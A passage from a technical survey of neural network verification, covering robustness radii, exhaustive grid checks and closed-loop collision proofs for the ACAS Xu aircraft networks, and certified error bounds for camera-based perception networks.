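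The image results are also weaker than the word "exact" in the paper's full title suggests. The condition compares the correct class with a single rival, so each ball is robust only against misclassification as that rival. Covering every wrong digit would require nine searches from the same centre and using the smallest of the nine radii. Chehade and colleagues used a solver that guesses whether some ReLUs are on or off and searches exactly over the rest. It took 1.34 seconds per MNIST image instead of 10.48, but its answer is guaranteed to be the nearest violation only if the guesses are right. They report an error of up to 0.004. If that is a distance, it is at least 6% of most radii, and a ball that is too large by this amount contains violations.

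A safer procedure tracks the largest radius proved safe and the smallest radius with a known counterexample, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) does for balls around a given input. A verifier can keep testing the midpoint between the two until they are as close as the user wants. Stopping early leaves a wider gap, but the lower radius is still safe.

LEVIS starts from one labelled input and expands a ball as far as the network's prediction stays the same, even into areas where that prediction is wrong, so larger balls do not solve the labelling problem.

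*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) addresses coverage more directly. Its tool, PREMAP2, approximates the preimage of a specification (the set of inputs whose outputs satisfy it) and estimates the proportion of inputs in that set. The earlier version, PREMAP, could only handle fully connected networks of moderate size. PREMAP2 also works on convolutional networks, the usual design for images, when a sticker or a change in lighting obscures part of the picture. A sticker leaves the pixels outside it unchanged, so the proportion is calculated over a much smaller set than all possible images.

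## A finite grid: the aircraft collision-avoidance table

DeepSafe and Reluplex analysed aircraft networks that engineers had trained to imitate a lookup table. The table belongs to ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a collision-avoidance system under development, and it scores every possible advisory at every point of a finite grid. A computer can run a network on every grid point in seconds or minutes, and if the aircraft rounds its sensor readings to the grid, those runs cover every input the network can receive in flight.

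### The table and its compression

ACAS Xu steers one aircraft, the ownship, away from another, the intruder. Seven inputs describe an encounter: the distance between the aircraft, the intruder's direction as seen from the ownship, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and turns to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong). The system is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

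Dynamic programming fills the table by working backwards from the outcomes. Engineers choose a cost for a collision and a smaller one for each unnecessary manoeuvre, and they estimate how likely each state of an encounter is to lead to each other state one time step later. The score of advisory a in state s is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · min Q(s′, a′),

where c is the immediate cost and T is the probability that state s′ follows. The sum runs over all next states and the minimum over all next advisories a′. The advisory with the lowest score wins.

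Suppose a collision has a penalty of 1 and a turn has a penalty of 0.01. In the last second before two aircraft meet, flying straight causes a collision with probability 0.8 and turning with probability 0.1, so the scores are 0.8 and 0.11. One second earlier, turning resolves the conflict with probability 0.95 and otherwise leads to that last-second state, where the better score is 0.11. Turning therefore scores 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.11 = 0.0155. If flying straight resolves the conflict half the time, it scores 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055, so the table's advice is to turn. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, built a simplified system for vertical manoeuvres this way, with rewards in place of penalties. When a step ends between grid points, they interpolate between the scores of nearby points.

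Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* that the initial ACAS Xu tables took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores hardly vary reduced this to about 2 GB, which may still be too much for certified avionics hardware. They also report 120 million grid points with five scores each. At four bytes per score, that is 2.4 GB, so the count probably describes the reduced table.

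The networks reduce the table's size by another factor of a thousand. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each takes the other five inputs, has six layers of 50 ReLUs and returns five scores. That makes 13,305 weights per network and about 600,000 in total, or 2.4 MB. Only one network runs at a time, which keeps each lookup fast. Training penalized errors in the scores more heavily if they changed the winning advisory.

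### Properties of a box

Most proofs about these networks concern boxes, which restrict each input to a range. Katz and colleagues proposed ten such properties in *Reluplex*. The first, φ₁, covers a distant intruder that is much slower than the ownship. The documentation of CAISAR, a verification tool, gives its bounds:

if distance ≥ 55,947.691 ft, ownship speed ≥ 1,145 ft/s and intruder speed ≤ 60 ft/s, then the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500.

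The two angles can take any value. The system works at distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, so this box contains about 0.02% of the operating range. The table shows Reluplex's results on φ₁ and six of the other properties.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁: distant, slow intruder, so clear of conflict scores below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
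| φ₂: similar conditions, so clear of conflict is never the worst choice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| φ₃: intruder straight ahead, so never clear of conflict | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| φ₅: intruder near and approaching from the left, so strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| φ₇: large vertical separation, so never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| φ₈: large vertical separation after weak left, so clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
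| φ₉: intruder near after weak right, so a different turn | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |

The counterexamples to φ₂ were acceptable. The networks favour whatever they advised before, so after advising a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even if the intruder is far away. The counterexample to φ₈ was an error, because the network contradicted the table on that input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy.

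Verifiers soon became much faster. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) report that a 2020 verifier could settle φ₁ to φ₄ within ten minutes per case, although φ₇, which has a large input box, still took 1.7 hours.

### Rounding every input to the grid

Jia and Rinard put a rounding step q in front of the network f, so the system computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x). A program can then prove a property for every input in a box by running f on the grid points to which those inputs can round, without reasoning about the network's neurons. The outputs from one pass over the whole grid cover everything the rounded network can do, so they are enough to check every property of this kind.

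They could not test this on the original networks' grid. The developers told them that, for regulatory reasons, they could not provide the training data. Jia and Rinard therefore generated a new table with HorizontalCAS, an open-source relative of ACAS Xu, after modifying it so that both speeds could vary, and trained their own networks on it. For each previous advisory and each time to loss of vertical separation, the new grid has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, which makes

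32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points.

Enumeration on one processor core was compared with ReluVal on several. ReluVal is a verifier that splits a box of inputs into pieces and bounds the network's output on each.

| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, φ₉ only | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Enumeration, 60 grid points for φ₉ | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

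The large network has 5.7 times as many weights as the small one. Full enumeration took 2.3 times as long on it, while ReluVal took 275 times as long. Jia and Rinard claim a speed-up of tens of thousands, which is the ratio of ReluVal's 171 seconds on the large network to 0.002 seconds. On the small network that ratio is about 300, and full enumeration is only 1.6 times as fast as ReluVal's single proof. The two methods also prove different things, because ReluVal covers all inputs between the grid points without rounding. Still, at the large network's rate of about a million points per second, a single core could check all 120 million points of the ACAS Xu table in two minutes.

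Checking every grid point also shows how well a network reproduces its table. The large network selects the same advisory as the table at 98.54% of the points and a different one at about 12,600. A program can list all these exceptions, and an aircraft could store them alongside the network.

Jia and Rinard's account of φ₉ is inconsistent about the required advisory. Their specification requires the network to advise strong left after a previous advisory of weak right, but their results section describes checking that the network advises weak right at all 60 points. Strong left must be the intended answer, because the box places the intruder 8 to 23 degrees to the right of the ownship's nose and flying in almost the opposite direction, so a right turn would take the ownship towards it. Checking for either advisory takes the same time, but a program that checked for weak right would have tested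 a different property.

The 60 points also appear to be too few. The directions on the grid are 0.157 radians apart, and the box for φ₉, which runs from −0.4 to −0.14, contains two of them, −0.314 and −0.157. Directions between −0.4 and −0.393 are also in the box but round to −0.471, which is outside it. The box contains one heading, two ownship speeds and three intruder speeds, so 60 points correspond to five distances and only two directions. Adding the third direction makes 90. Jia and Rinard's definition includes the missing points, and checking them would take about another millisecond.

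### What rounding changes

The proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs to the grid. Without rounding, the original network may give any advisory for inputs between grid points, because running it on the grid tests only those points.

Rounding makes the advisory constant within each cell of the grid, so it can change only at cell edges. With grid speeds of 100 and 150 feet per second, 124.9 rounds to 100 and 125.1 rounds to 150, and the two may get opposite advisories. Rounding therefore doesn't provide global robustness over the unrounded inputs, which still form one connected group. But it makes local robustness easy to certify, because an input is robust at any radius smaller than its distance to the nearest cell edge, and at larger radii if the neighbouring cells share its advisory.

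The cells are large. Directions are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. This moves its position sideways by about 160 feet at a distance of 2,000 feet, and by 3,900 feet at 50,000 feet, nearly eight times the radius of the collision zone. Jia and Rinard defend the loss of precision by citing simulations in which the system used the nearest table entry and still avoided collisions effectively. However, Katz and colleagues report that a network can sometimes outperform the table because its output varies continuously. Rounding gives up this advantage, though a finer grid would recover some of it. Halving the spacing of all five inputs multiplies the number of points by about 32, and enumerating them would take half a minute for the large network.

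Adding inputs increases checking time far more than refining the grid does. With 15 values per input, five inputs have 759,375 combinations and ten have 577 billion. At a million combinations per second, checking every combination would take almost a week for ten inputs and about 14,000 years for fifteen.

### Complexity when the number of inputs is fixed

Having few inputs also helps verifiers that reason about neurons. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proves that the time to verify a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with the number of ReLUs, provided that the number of inputs is fixed and a fixed set of linear inequalities gives the input and output conditions.

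The proof is geometric. Each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a flat surface that cuts the input space in two. In d dimensions, N such cuts produce at most

1 + N + C(N, 2) + … + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N cuts. For fixed d, this grows roughly as Nᵈ. Inside a region, the network is linear, so linear programs settle the property there. With five inputs and 300 ReLUs in a single layer, there are at most about 20 billion regions, compared with 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, conceivable on-off patterns. The number of inputs appears in the exponent, so the result is consistent with the NP-completeness of the general problem, whose proof uses a separate network input for each variable of a logical formula.

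The paper extends the result to two-level lattice networks, which compute maximums of minimums of linear functions, but not to deep networks in general. The ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers, and the number of linear regions in a deep network can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but enumerating the inputs avoids this problem.

Rounding inside the network has a very different effect from rounding its inputs. To save memory and energy, many devices run networks that calculate with numbers of only a few bits, which is what engineers usually mean by "quantized" networks. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, prove that verifying them bit by bit is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists expect some of those problems to be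 much harder than any in NP. One practical obstacle is that rounding turns the sloping part of each ReLU into a staircase, which makes linear programming of little help.

The proof uses numbers whose length in bits grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so it doesn't show that 8-bit networks are this hard. For a fixed number of bits, anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, so the search for one is in NP. If such a network has few inputs, enumeration is again an option. At the rate above, checking all combinations of five 4-bit inputs (about a million) takes a second, and checking all combinations of five 8-bit inputs (1.1 trillion) takes 13 days.

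### Proofs over real numbers and the deployed program

Reluplex calculates in double precision. Katz and colleagues added checks that limit the accumulated rounding error, but they acknowledge that these do not guarantee soundness. More careful verifiers account for their own rounding errors, but they still analyse the network as if it computed in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues could therefore get wrong results from them using networks that behave differently when deployed. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because it still wouldn't be analysing the function that the deployed network computes.

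The order of additions is one source of the difference. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Software libraries choose the order to suit the hardware and the number of inputs they process together. Szász and colleagues hid a detector for the order of additions in a digit classifier. When one library ran this classifier on a graphics processor, the classifier labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when the images were processed one at a time.

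Jia and Rinard recommend running the enumeration on the target system, or an accurate simulation of it, to avoid the problem. But they timed it on a workstation using large batches, and an aircraft would presumably evaluate one encounter at a time. A strict proof has to use the aircraft's hardware, software, precision and batch size, and the hardware has to give the same result every time. This would take longer but is feasible. Even if each run took a millisecond, 860,672 runs would finish in 14 minutes, and all 45 networks, on grids of the same size, in 11 hours.

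Input rounding also makes small errors in the rounding step harmless. If an error moves a reading near a cell's edge into the neighbouring cell, the network still receives a grid point that the program has tested. When a property covers only a box of inputs, the neighbouring point may lie just outside the box, so the program should test those points too.

Unless a network was built to deceive verifiers, adding numbers in a different order usually changes only the last digits of a score. Such a small change can affect the advisory only when the top two scores are almost equal. A pass over the grid can record the smallest gap between the best and second-best scores. If this gap is far larger than any possible rounding error, the result should hold on other machines too.

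### Safety over a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single run of a network, but an encounter can last more than two minutes. The system issues a new advisory every second, and each turn changes the next input. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed entire encounters in which the original networks issued the advisories. They assumed ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, constant speeds and an intruder that flies in a straight line.

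Their method also relies on rounding, but it rounds the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft and searches backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were already at the same altitude.
2. For each cell, compute every state that would have led into it one second earlier under the last advisory.
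3. Run the network on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and discard the ones where it would have chosen a different advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no encounter ends in that cell. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range, it has found an encounter that starts normally and ends in a collision.
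5. Replay that encounter without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, use a finer grid and search again.

The first attempt divided the collisions into 1,267,200 cells. Finding an encounter that ended in a collision usually took less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. In one encounter, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get away. In another, the system caused the collision by turning the ownship back into the path of an intruder behind it, when the ownship was already moving away from that path.

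In a third encounter, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the value for the intruder's direction jumped from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. Jia and Rinard's grid includes both −π and π, so checking every point on such a grid could reveal every case in which a network gives different advisories for the same direction.

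Random simulation rarely finds such cases. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so more than nine batches in ten would contain no collision. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, ran similar simulations and report a rate of 0.0008 when they varied all the inputs at equal altitude. Their table labels this figure both as a percentage and as collisions per million runs, but only the percentage makes sense, because a million runs cannot produce a fraction of a collision. This is 8 collisions per million, close to Bak and Tran's 11. When the intruder flew in a constant turn instead of a straight line, the rate was 50 to 75 times as high.

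Bak and Tran did prove safety under narrower conditions. When the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, no encounter in the rounded system ends in a collision. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the unrounded system at 964.1. The proof checks the distance between the aircraft only once per second, so it could miss a collision that happens between checks. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran describe how to extend the method to continuous time.

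The method is efficient for a system with so few inputs. With both speeds fixed, Bak and Tran used it to prove the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds, while an earlier forward analysis of the simpler HorizontalCAS took 227 hours of processor time. Their server had 128 virtual processors, so the saving in total computation is about a hundredfold, much smaller than the ratio of the two figures.

Proofs without rounding have covered only small sets of encounters. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues chose ten encounters at equal altitude, allowed some uncertainty in the starting positions, and used two verifiers to prove that none of these encounters leads to a collision. This is compatible with the collisions Bak and Tran found, because the ten sets contain only a tiny part of the possible encounters. Sheikhi and Bak consider a proof for the full operating range beyond current tools.

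The proofs of single-input properties still hold for these networks, even though the networks cause collisions. For example, Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks it checked for φ₃ advises clear of conflict when the intruder is straight ahead. This guarantees a turn at that moment, but the turn may come too late, or a later advisory may reverse it. Agreement with the table at every grid point would not guarantee safety either, since the table minimises the expected penalty for collisions and unnecessary turns, and can allow a rare collision to avoid many unnecessary turns. Bak and Tran did not replay their encounters with the original table, so it is unclear whether the compression caused the collisions.

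A property of single inputs can guarantee safety over time if it accounts for how the aircraft move. Julian and colleagues call an advisory "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it until the next decision and then still avoid a collision by changing course, even in the worst case. If the system always chooses a safeable advisory when one exists, an encounter that begins with a safeable option can't end in a collision. Each decision then needs only one check, which a verifier can perform for all inputs in a region.

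Julian and colleagues applied this idea to the networks for their simplified vertical system. They took the states in which some advisories were safeable and others were not, divided them into small regions, and used Reluplex to check whether a network ever gave an unsafeable advisory there. The 42,032 searches took 11 hours and found 3,957 counterexamples, most of them cases in which the network advised "clear of conflict". A counterexample doesn't always mean a collision, because they deliberately made the unsafe regions too large. If the searches had found no counterexamples, the networks would have been safe for every encounter that began with a safeable option, provided that the aircraft moved as the model assumed.

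## Images that a known scene can produce

The collision-avoidance networks take only five numbers, so a program can test every combination on a grid. A camera image has far too many pixels for that. But if the camera looks at a known scene, a few numbers, such as the camera's position and direction, determine the whole image. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) use these numbers to define the input set as every image that the camera can record from a stated range of positions. Their verifier, Tiler, proves a limit on how far a network's answer can be from the truth on any of these images.

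### Describing images through the scene

The specification has three parts. The state space S contains the states of the world in which the network should work. The observation process g gives, for each state s, the set g(s) of images that the camera can record in that state. The third part is a rule for the true answer in each state. The input set is then

all x such that x is in g(s) for some s in S.

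In Yang and Rinard's main experiment, the state is a camera's sideways offset from the centreline of a road and its viewing angle. The network estimates both from a 32-by-32-pixel image. The images this scene can produce form a two-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space, so they make up a tiny part of the input domain.

Each image comes from a state, so the specification includes the correct answer, which the robustness formulas leave out. A network that reports an offset of 0 for every image is robust at any radius, but if the camera can be up to 40 units from the centreline, Tiler would give that network an error bound of 40. DeepSafe required the assumption that one label was correct throughout a region. Here the geometry of the scene provides the correct answer for every image, so the remaining assumption is that the scene description is accurate.

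Two camera positions can produce the same image. Both positions then count as correct, and the network's error is the distance from its output to the farther one. If the two positions are 10 units apart, no network can have an error below 5 on that image.

### From tiles to an error bound

Tiler handles the infinitely many camera positions in five steps:

1. Cut the state space into small tiles that together cover all of it.
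2. For each tile, find the range of true answers, from l to u.
3. Enclose all the images that the tile can produce in a box, which gives each pixel its own range of brightness.
4. Use a solver to bound the network's output on the box, from l′ to u′.
5. Compute the error bound for the tile:

e = max(u′ − l, u − l′).

The first term is the largest possible overestimate, and the second is the largest underestimate. Suppose a tile covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1, and the solver finds outputs between 9.6 and 10.9. The network can overestimate by at most 10.9 − 10.0 = 0.9 and underestimate by at most 10.1 − 9.6 = 0.5, so its error on this tile is at most 0.9. Even a perfect network would get a bound of 0.1, because the formula compares the output for one end of the tile with the true offset at the other.

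The third step requires a precise model of the camera. In Yang and Rinard's scene, the road is flat, the sky is black, and the road's brightness depends only on distance from the centreline. Each pixel in the lower half of the image shows the point where a ray from the camera meets the road. As the camera moves within a tile, that point sweeps over a small region, and the brightest and darkest places in the region give the pixel's range of possible values.

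For example, the ray for a pixel just below the horizon can meet the road 250 units ahead. Turning the camera by 0.1 degrees moves the meeting point sideways by about 0.44 units, and shifting the camera by 0.1 units adds another 0.1. At the edge of a side line, brightness rises from 0.3 to 1.0 over 2 units, so this pixel's brightness can vary by about 0.19 within the tile. A pixel that shows only plain road doesn't vary.

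The box treats these ranges as independent, so it includes images in which one pixel is at its brightest and its neighbour at its darkest, although no camera position produces that combination. The proof is still valid, but the extra images can loosen the error bound.

### The road-camera experiment

Yang and Rinard allowed offsets from −40 to 40 units and angles from −60 to 60 degrees. They suggest about 5 centimetres per unit as a realistic scale, which makes each lane 2.5 metres wide. Their network had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 ReLUs. They trained it on 130,000 images from a slightly wider range of positions.

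With tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, there were 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles. Each tile needed four searches, to find the smallest and largest value of each of the two outputs. The solver finished in about 15 hours on 40 processors, or roughly half a second of processor time per search.

| Quantity | Largest error found by sampling | Bound on 99% of positions | Bound on all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
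| Offset | 9.12 units | 2.65 units | 12.66 units |
| Angle | 4.08° | 3.69° | 7.13° |

At the suggested scale, the offset bound for all positions is 63 centimetres, a quarter of a lane. Most of that is the network's own error, since sampling found a real image on which it was off by 46 centimetres. Even an exact verifier could not bring the bound below that. The percentages give every position equal weight, although a car on a road spends little time pointing 60 degrees away from its direction of travel. Tiler's map of the error bounds across the state space is therefore more informative than either figure.

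Smaller tiles give tighter bounds, but more of them are needed to cover the space. Large tiles can also be slow, because they leave more ReLUs undecided. Yang and Rinard's adaptive version starts with tiles of 0.2 and splits only those that fail or exceed a time limit. In 9 hours, it proved that the network's errors stay within 2.65 units and 3.69 degrees on 99.7% of the state space. Proving the same share with tiles of 0.05 throughout took 45.5 hours.

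The number of pixels affects only the work per tile, but each number added to the scene's description multiplies the number of tiles, as it did for the aircraft grid. If the camera's height also varied and Tiler divided it into 100 intervals, there would be 96 million tiles, which would take about two months to process at the same speed. Weather, traffic and worn paint would add many more numbers, and it may not be possible to describe them this way.

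Yang and Rinard also tested classifiers that used measurements from LiDAR, a sensor that finds distances with laser beams, to recognise whether a sign was square, triangular or round. The simulated noise followed a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so no finite box could contain every possible measurement. They therefore widened the range of distances allowed for each beam by five standard deviations. At most one scan in 1,700 from each position then falls outside its box, or one every three minutes at ten scans a second, though the classifier may still be right on those scans.

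With 5,400 tiles per shape, Tiler proved an ordinary network correct on 96.9% of the state space in 4.8 hours. It proved a binarized network correct on 96.3% in 35 seconds. Some counterexamples in the remaining tiles did not look like the sign and existed only because the boxes were too large. Others did look like the sign to a person, but the network still misclassified them.

### Checking an image at run time

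A proof about images of one road does not help if the camera is looking at another road. In the first version of their paper, Yang and Rinard report no practical way to decide whether a given image belongs to the input set, even for their simple scene. In the later version, they check whether the image lies in any of the 960,000 boxes.

If the image lies in none of these regions, no camera position in the stated range could have produced it, and the program flags it. The network still returns an offset and an angle, but the proof does not cover them. Yang and Rinard leave the response to the user. A vehicle might switch to another sensor or stop.

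A box may contain images outside the input set. For such an image, the network's output is still within the tile's error bound of every true answer on that tile, so it is nearly right for a similar image that the scene can produce. If the image shows a different, similar-looking road, the output may be wrong about that road. When an image lies in several boxes, its error bound is the largest of the corresponding tiles' bounds, since it could have come from any of those tiles.

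Searching every box takes 1.04 seconds per image. Yang and Rinard speed this up by using the network's prediction. The bounds guarantee that any box containing the image belongs to a tile within 12.66 units and 7.13 degrees of the prediction, so the program can skip the other tiles. That leaves about 4% of the tiles and cuts the search to 0.04 seconds. The faster search gives the same answer as the full search for every image, including illegal ones. The boxes take up about 2 GB at one byte per value.

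In a test with 500 images of each type, the check accepted every image from the scene and rejected every image with random noise and every image of a road with a double centreline and wider lanes. It had to accept the images from the scene because of how the boxes are constructed. The noisy images were easy to reject because the upper half of every legal image is black sky, and changing any of those 512 pixels by one brightness level puts an image outside every box.

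For the same reason, the check would reject nearly every image from a real camera. Adding the camera's noise to the observation process and widening the boxes to match would fix this, but wider boxes give larger error bounds. The description of the scene would also have to include shadows and other vehicles.

### Images from a trained generator

Few scenes are simple enough to describe with equations. Another approach is to train a second network, called a generator, to produce realistic images for each state. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing. (This is a different Katz from the one who led the work on *Reluplex*.)

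A generator trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator produces an image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two latent variables for everything else that affects the picture, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. Its output feeds directly into the network that steers the aircraft, so the two form a single network with four inputs. A verifier can then check the steering without searching the space of all images.

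Katz, Corso and colleagues also used this arrangement to prove where an aircraft would move. They divided its possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells (128 × 128). For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles for any image the generator could produce. The equations of motion then gave every cell the aircraft could reach next. By chaining these steps, they proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. They could not rule out that an aircraft near the runway's edge and pointing outwards would leave the runway.

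Such a proof could also start from a bound like Tiler's. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* separates the perception network, which estimates the state, from the controller, which acts on the estimate. For the taxiing aircraft, the controller computes the steering angle in degrees by multiplying the estimated distance in metres by −0.74 and the estimated heading error in degrees by −0.44, then adding the results. Estimation errors of at most 0.5 metres and 2 degrees therefore change the steering angle by at most 1.25 degrees. Analyzing the combined network can give a tighter range, because the two worst errors may never occur on the same image.

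All these guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces wet tarmac, the proof does not cover rain. A poor generator can even make the proof easier. One of the generators that Katz, Corso and colleagues trained seemed to show the runway only between the painted dashes. A controller that swerved whenever a dash appeared could be verified using those images.

Katz, Corso and colleagues acknowledged this dependence and measured it. For each training image, a solver found the closest image that the generator could produce. The distances were larger for the generator they rejected, which left out the dashes, than for the one they used. But they compared the generator only with its own training images, which all came from one simulator and a single 200-metre stretch of runway. The measurement therefore could not show how well the generator would work at another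 time of day or in other weather, and they left both to future work.

After the first verification results, they also narrowed the range of the latent variables from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], because values near the edge often produced visibly flawed images. This removed 36% of the possible latent values. They report that it hardly affected the distances to the training images, so the restriction is probably harmless, but the final proof covers a smaller set than the original one.

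The distances could support a stronger guarantee. If a verifier proved the controller safe on every image within distance r of a generated image, the share of fresh camera images within that distance would estimate how often the proof applies, with a margin of error given by Hoeffding's inequality. Katz, Corso and colleagues suggest combining generated images with noise as a next step.

The opposite problem is a generator that produces images no camera would record. *Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models* (2019) assumes that a generator's images are varied and almost all realistic, and tests the second assumption on handwritten digits. Five people judged 100 generated images, of which four were "rubbish" or had the wrong label. The paper therefore requires a classifier to be correct on at least 96% of generated digits, to match human perception. Proving it correct on all of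 them would require right answers for images that don't show a digit.

In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) choose an interval of an image generator's latent variables and prove that a perception network's estimate stays within a stated distance of the correct value on every image generated from that interval. If the proof fails, the counterexample is a set of meaningful latent values, which is easier to interpret than pixel noise.

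### Verified vision in 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to describe more realistic scenes without depending on a trained generator. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) represent flat objects of known shape, such as traffic signs and runway markings, as sets of polygons. Their image model projects the corners of each polygon onto the camera's sensor, determines which pixels lie inside, and combines the polygons into a black-and-white image. The model has the structure of a neural network, but its weights come from the camera's dimensions and the object's geometry instead of training.

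Using this model, Santa Cruz and colleagues train networks that estimate the camera's full pose (three coordinates and three angles) with a certified limit on the error. The limit holds if the pose lies in a bounded region, the object is fully visible, the real image differs from the ideal one in at most a set number of pixels, and poses that produce the same image are close together. The last condition is needed because of the ambiguity problem described earlier. For example, a plain square looks the same after a quarter turn, so the allowed poses must exclude such a turn.

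Other objects in the picture could easily exceed the pixel limit. Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore added a detector that finds the object and a filter that removes the rest before the network estimates the pose. They tested the system on synthetic images and on real images from an event camera, which records changes in brightness. On the real images, its estimates of the camera's pose relative to a traffic sign agreed with the certified limit.

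A camera can move slightly without changing any pixel in a black-and-white image. Some earlier methods that Santa Cruz and colleagues describe use this to divide the space around an object into regions where the image stays the same. If a scene has few enough regions, a program could check the network on the image from each one.

*Abstract Rendering* (2025) handles more detailed scenes, using Gaussian splats, which represent a real place as a large number of soft, coloured blobs. For a continuous range of camera positions, such as a sideways movement of 10 centimetres, it calculates the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take. This is Tiler's third step, applied to a scene too detailed to write out by hand. The bounds apply to the splat model, which can differ from the real place. *QuantileGS* (2026) addresses that difference with statistical bounds on the colour errors of rendered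 images, so a guarantee that relied on them would hold with a stated probability.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), both by other researchers, also use trained networks. These world models learn to predict what a system will observe after each action, and the papers' guarantees depend on them just as the taxiing proof depends on its generator.

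The table compares how these methods describe their images and what they prove.

| Work | Images | Numbers that vary | What the proof limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Rinard | 32 by 32, grey | 2 for the camera | Error in offset and angle |
| Katz, Corso and colleagues | 8 by 16, grey | 2 for the aircraft, 2 latent | Path of the aircraft |
| Santa Cruz and colleagues | Black and white, flat object | 6 for the camera | Error in the camera's pose |
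| *Abstract Rendering* | Colour, detailed scene | Camera position and direction | Value of each pixel |

The taxiing images are small because the pipeline shrinks each camera picture before the controller receives it. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the originals were colour images of 200 by 360 pixels, and shrinking them made verification tractable. Each image goes from 216,000 values to 128. The proof still concerns the controller's real input, but the controller has to steer with very little detail.

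Aircraft landing is the most active application, and much of the work there does not attempt a proof for every image. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents runway datasets, describes work on verifying the robustness of networks that locate key points on a runway. It also describes a real-time landing system with run-time monitoring based on RAIM, a method from satellite navigation that checks whether redundant measurements agree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) appears to be the source for that system. Such a check doesn't need a list of all legal images to detect estimated points that don't fit together, but it can miss errors that are consistent with each other.

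*LARD 2.0* criticises most of this work for relying on proprietary data or a single simulator, and for rarely detailing the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which runways, weather and lighting a guarantee covers.

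## Sequences of tokens: small enough to enumerate, or too many

Tokens are discrete, unlike the camera positions that Tiler had to cover with boxes. A program can therefore run a network on every short sequence, as it can on every point of the aircraft grid. But each added token multiplies the number of sequences by the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, there are 16,777,216 sequences of length four and about 10³⁶ of length twenty.

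### A network that returns the largest number

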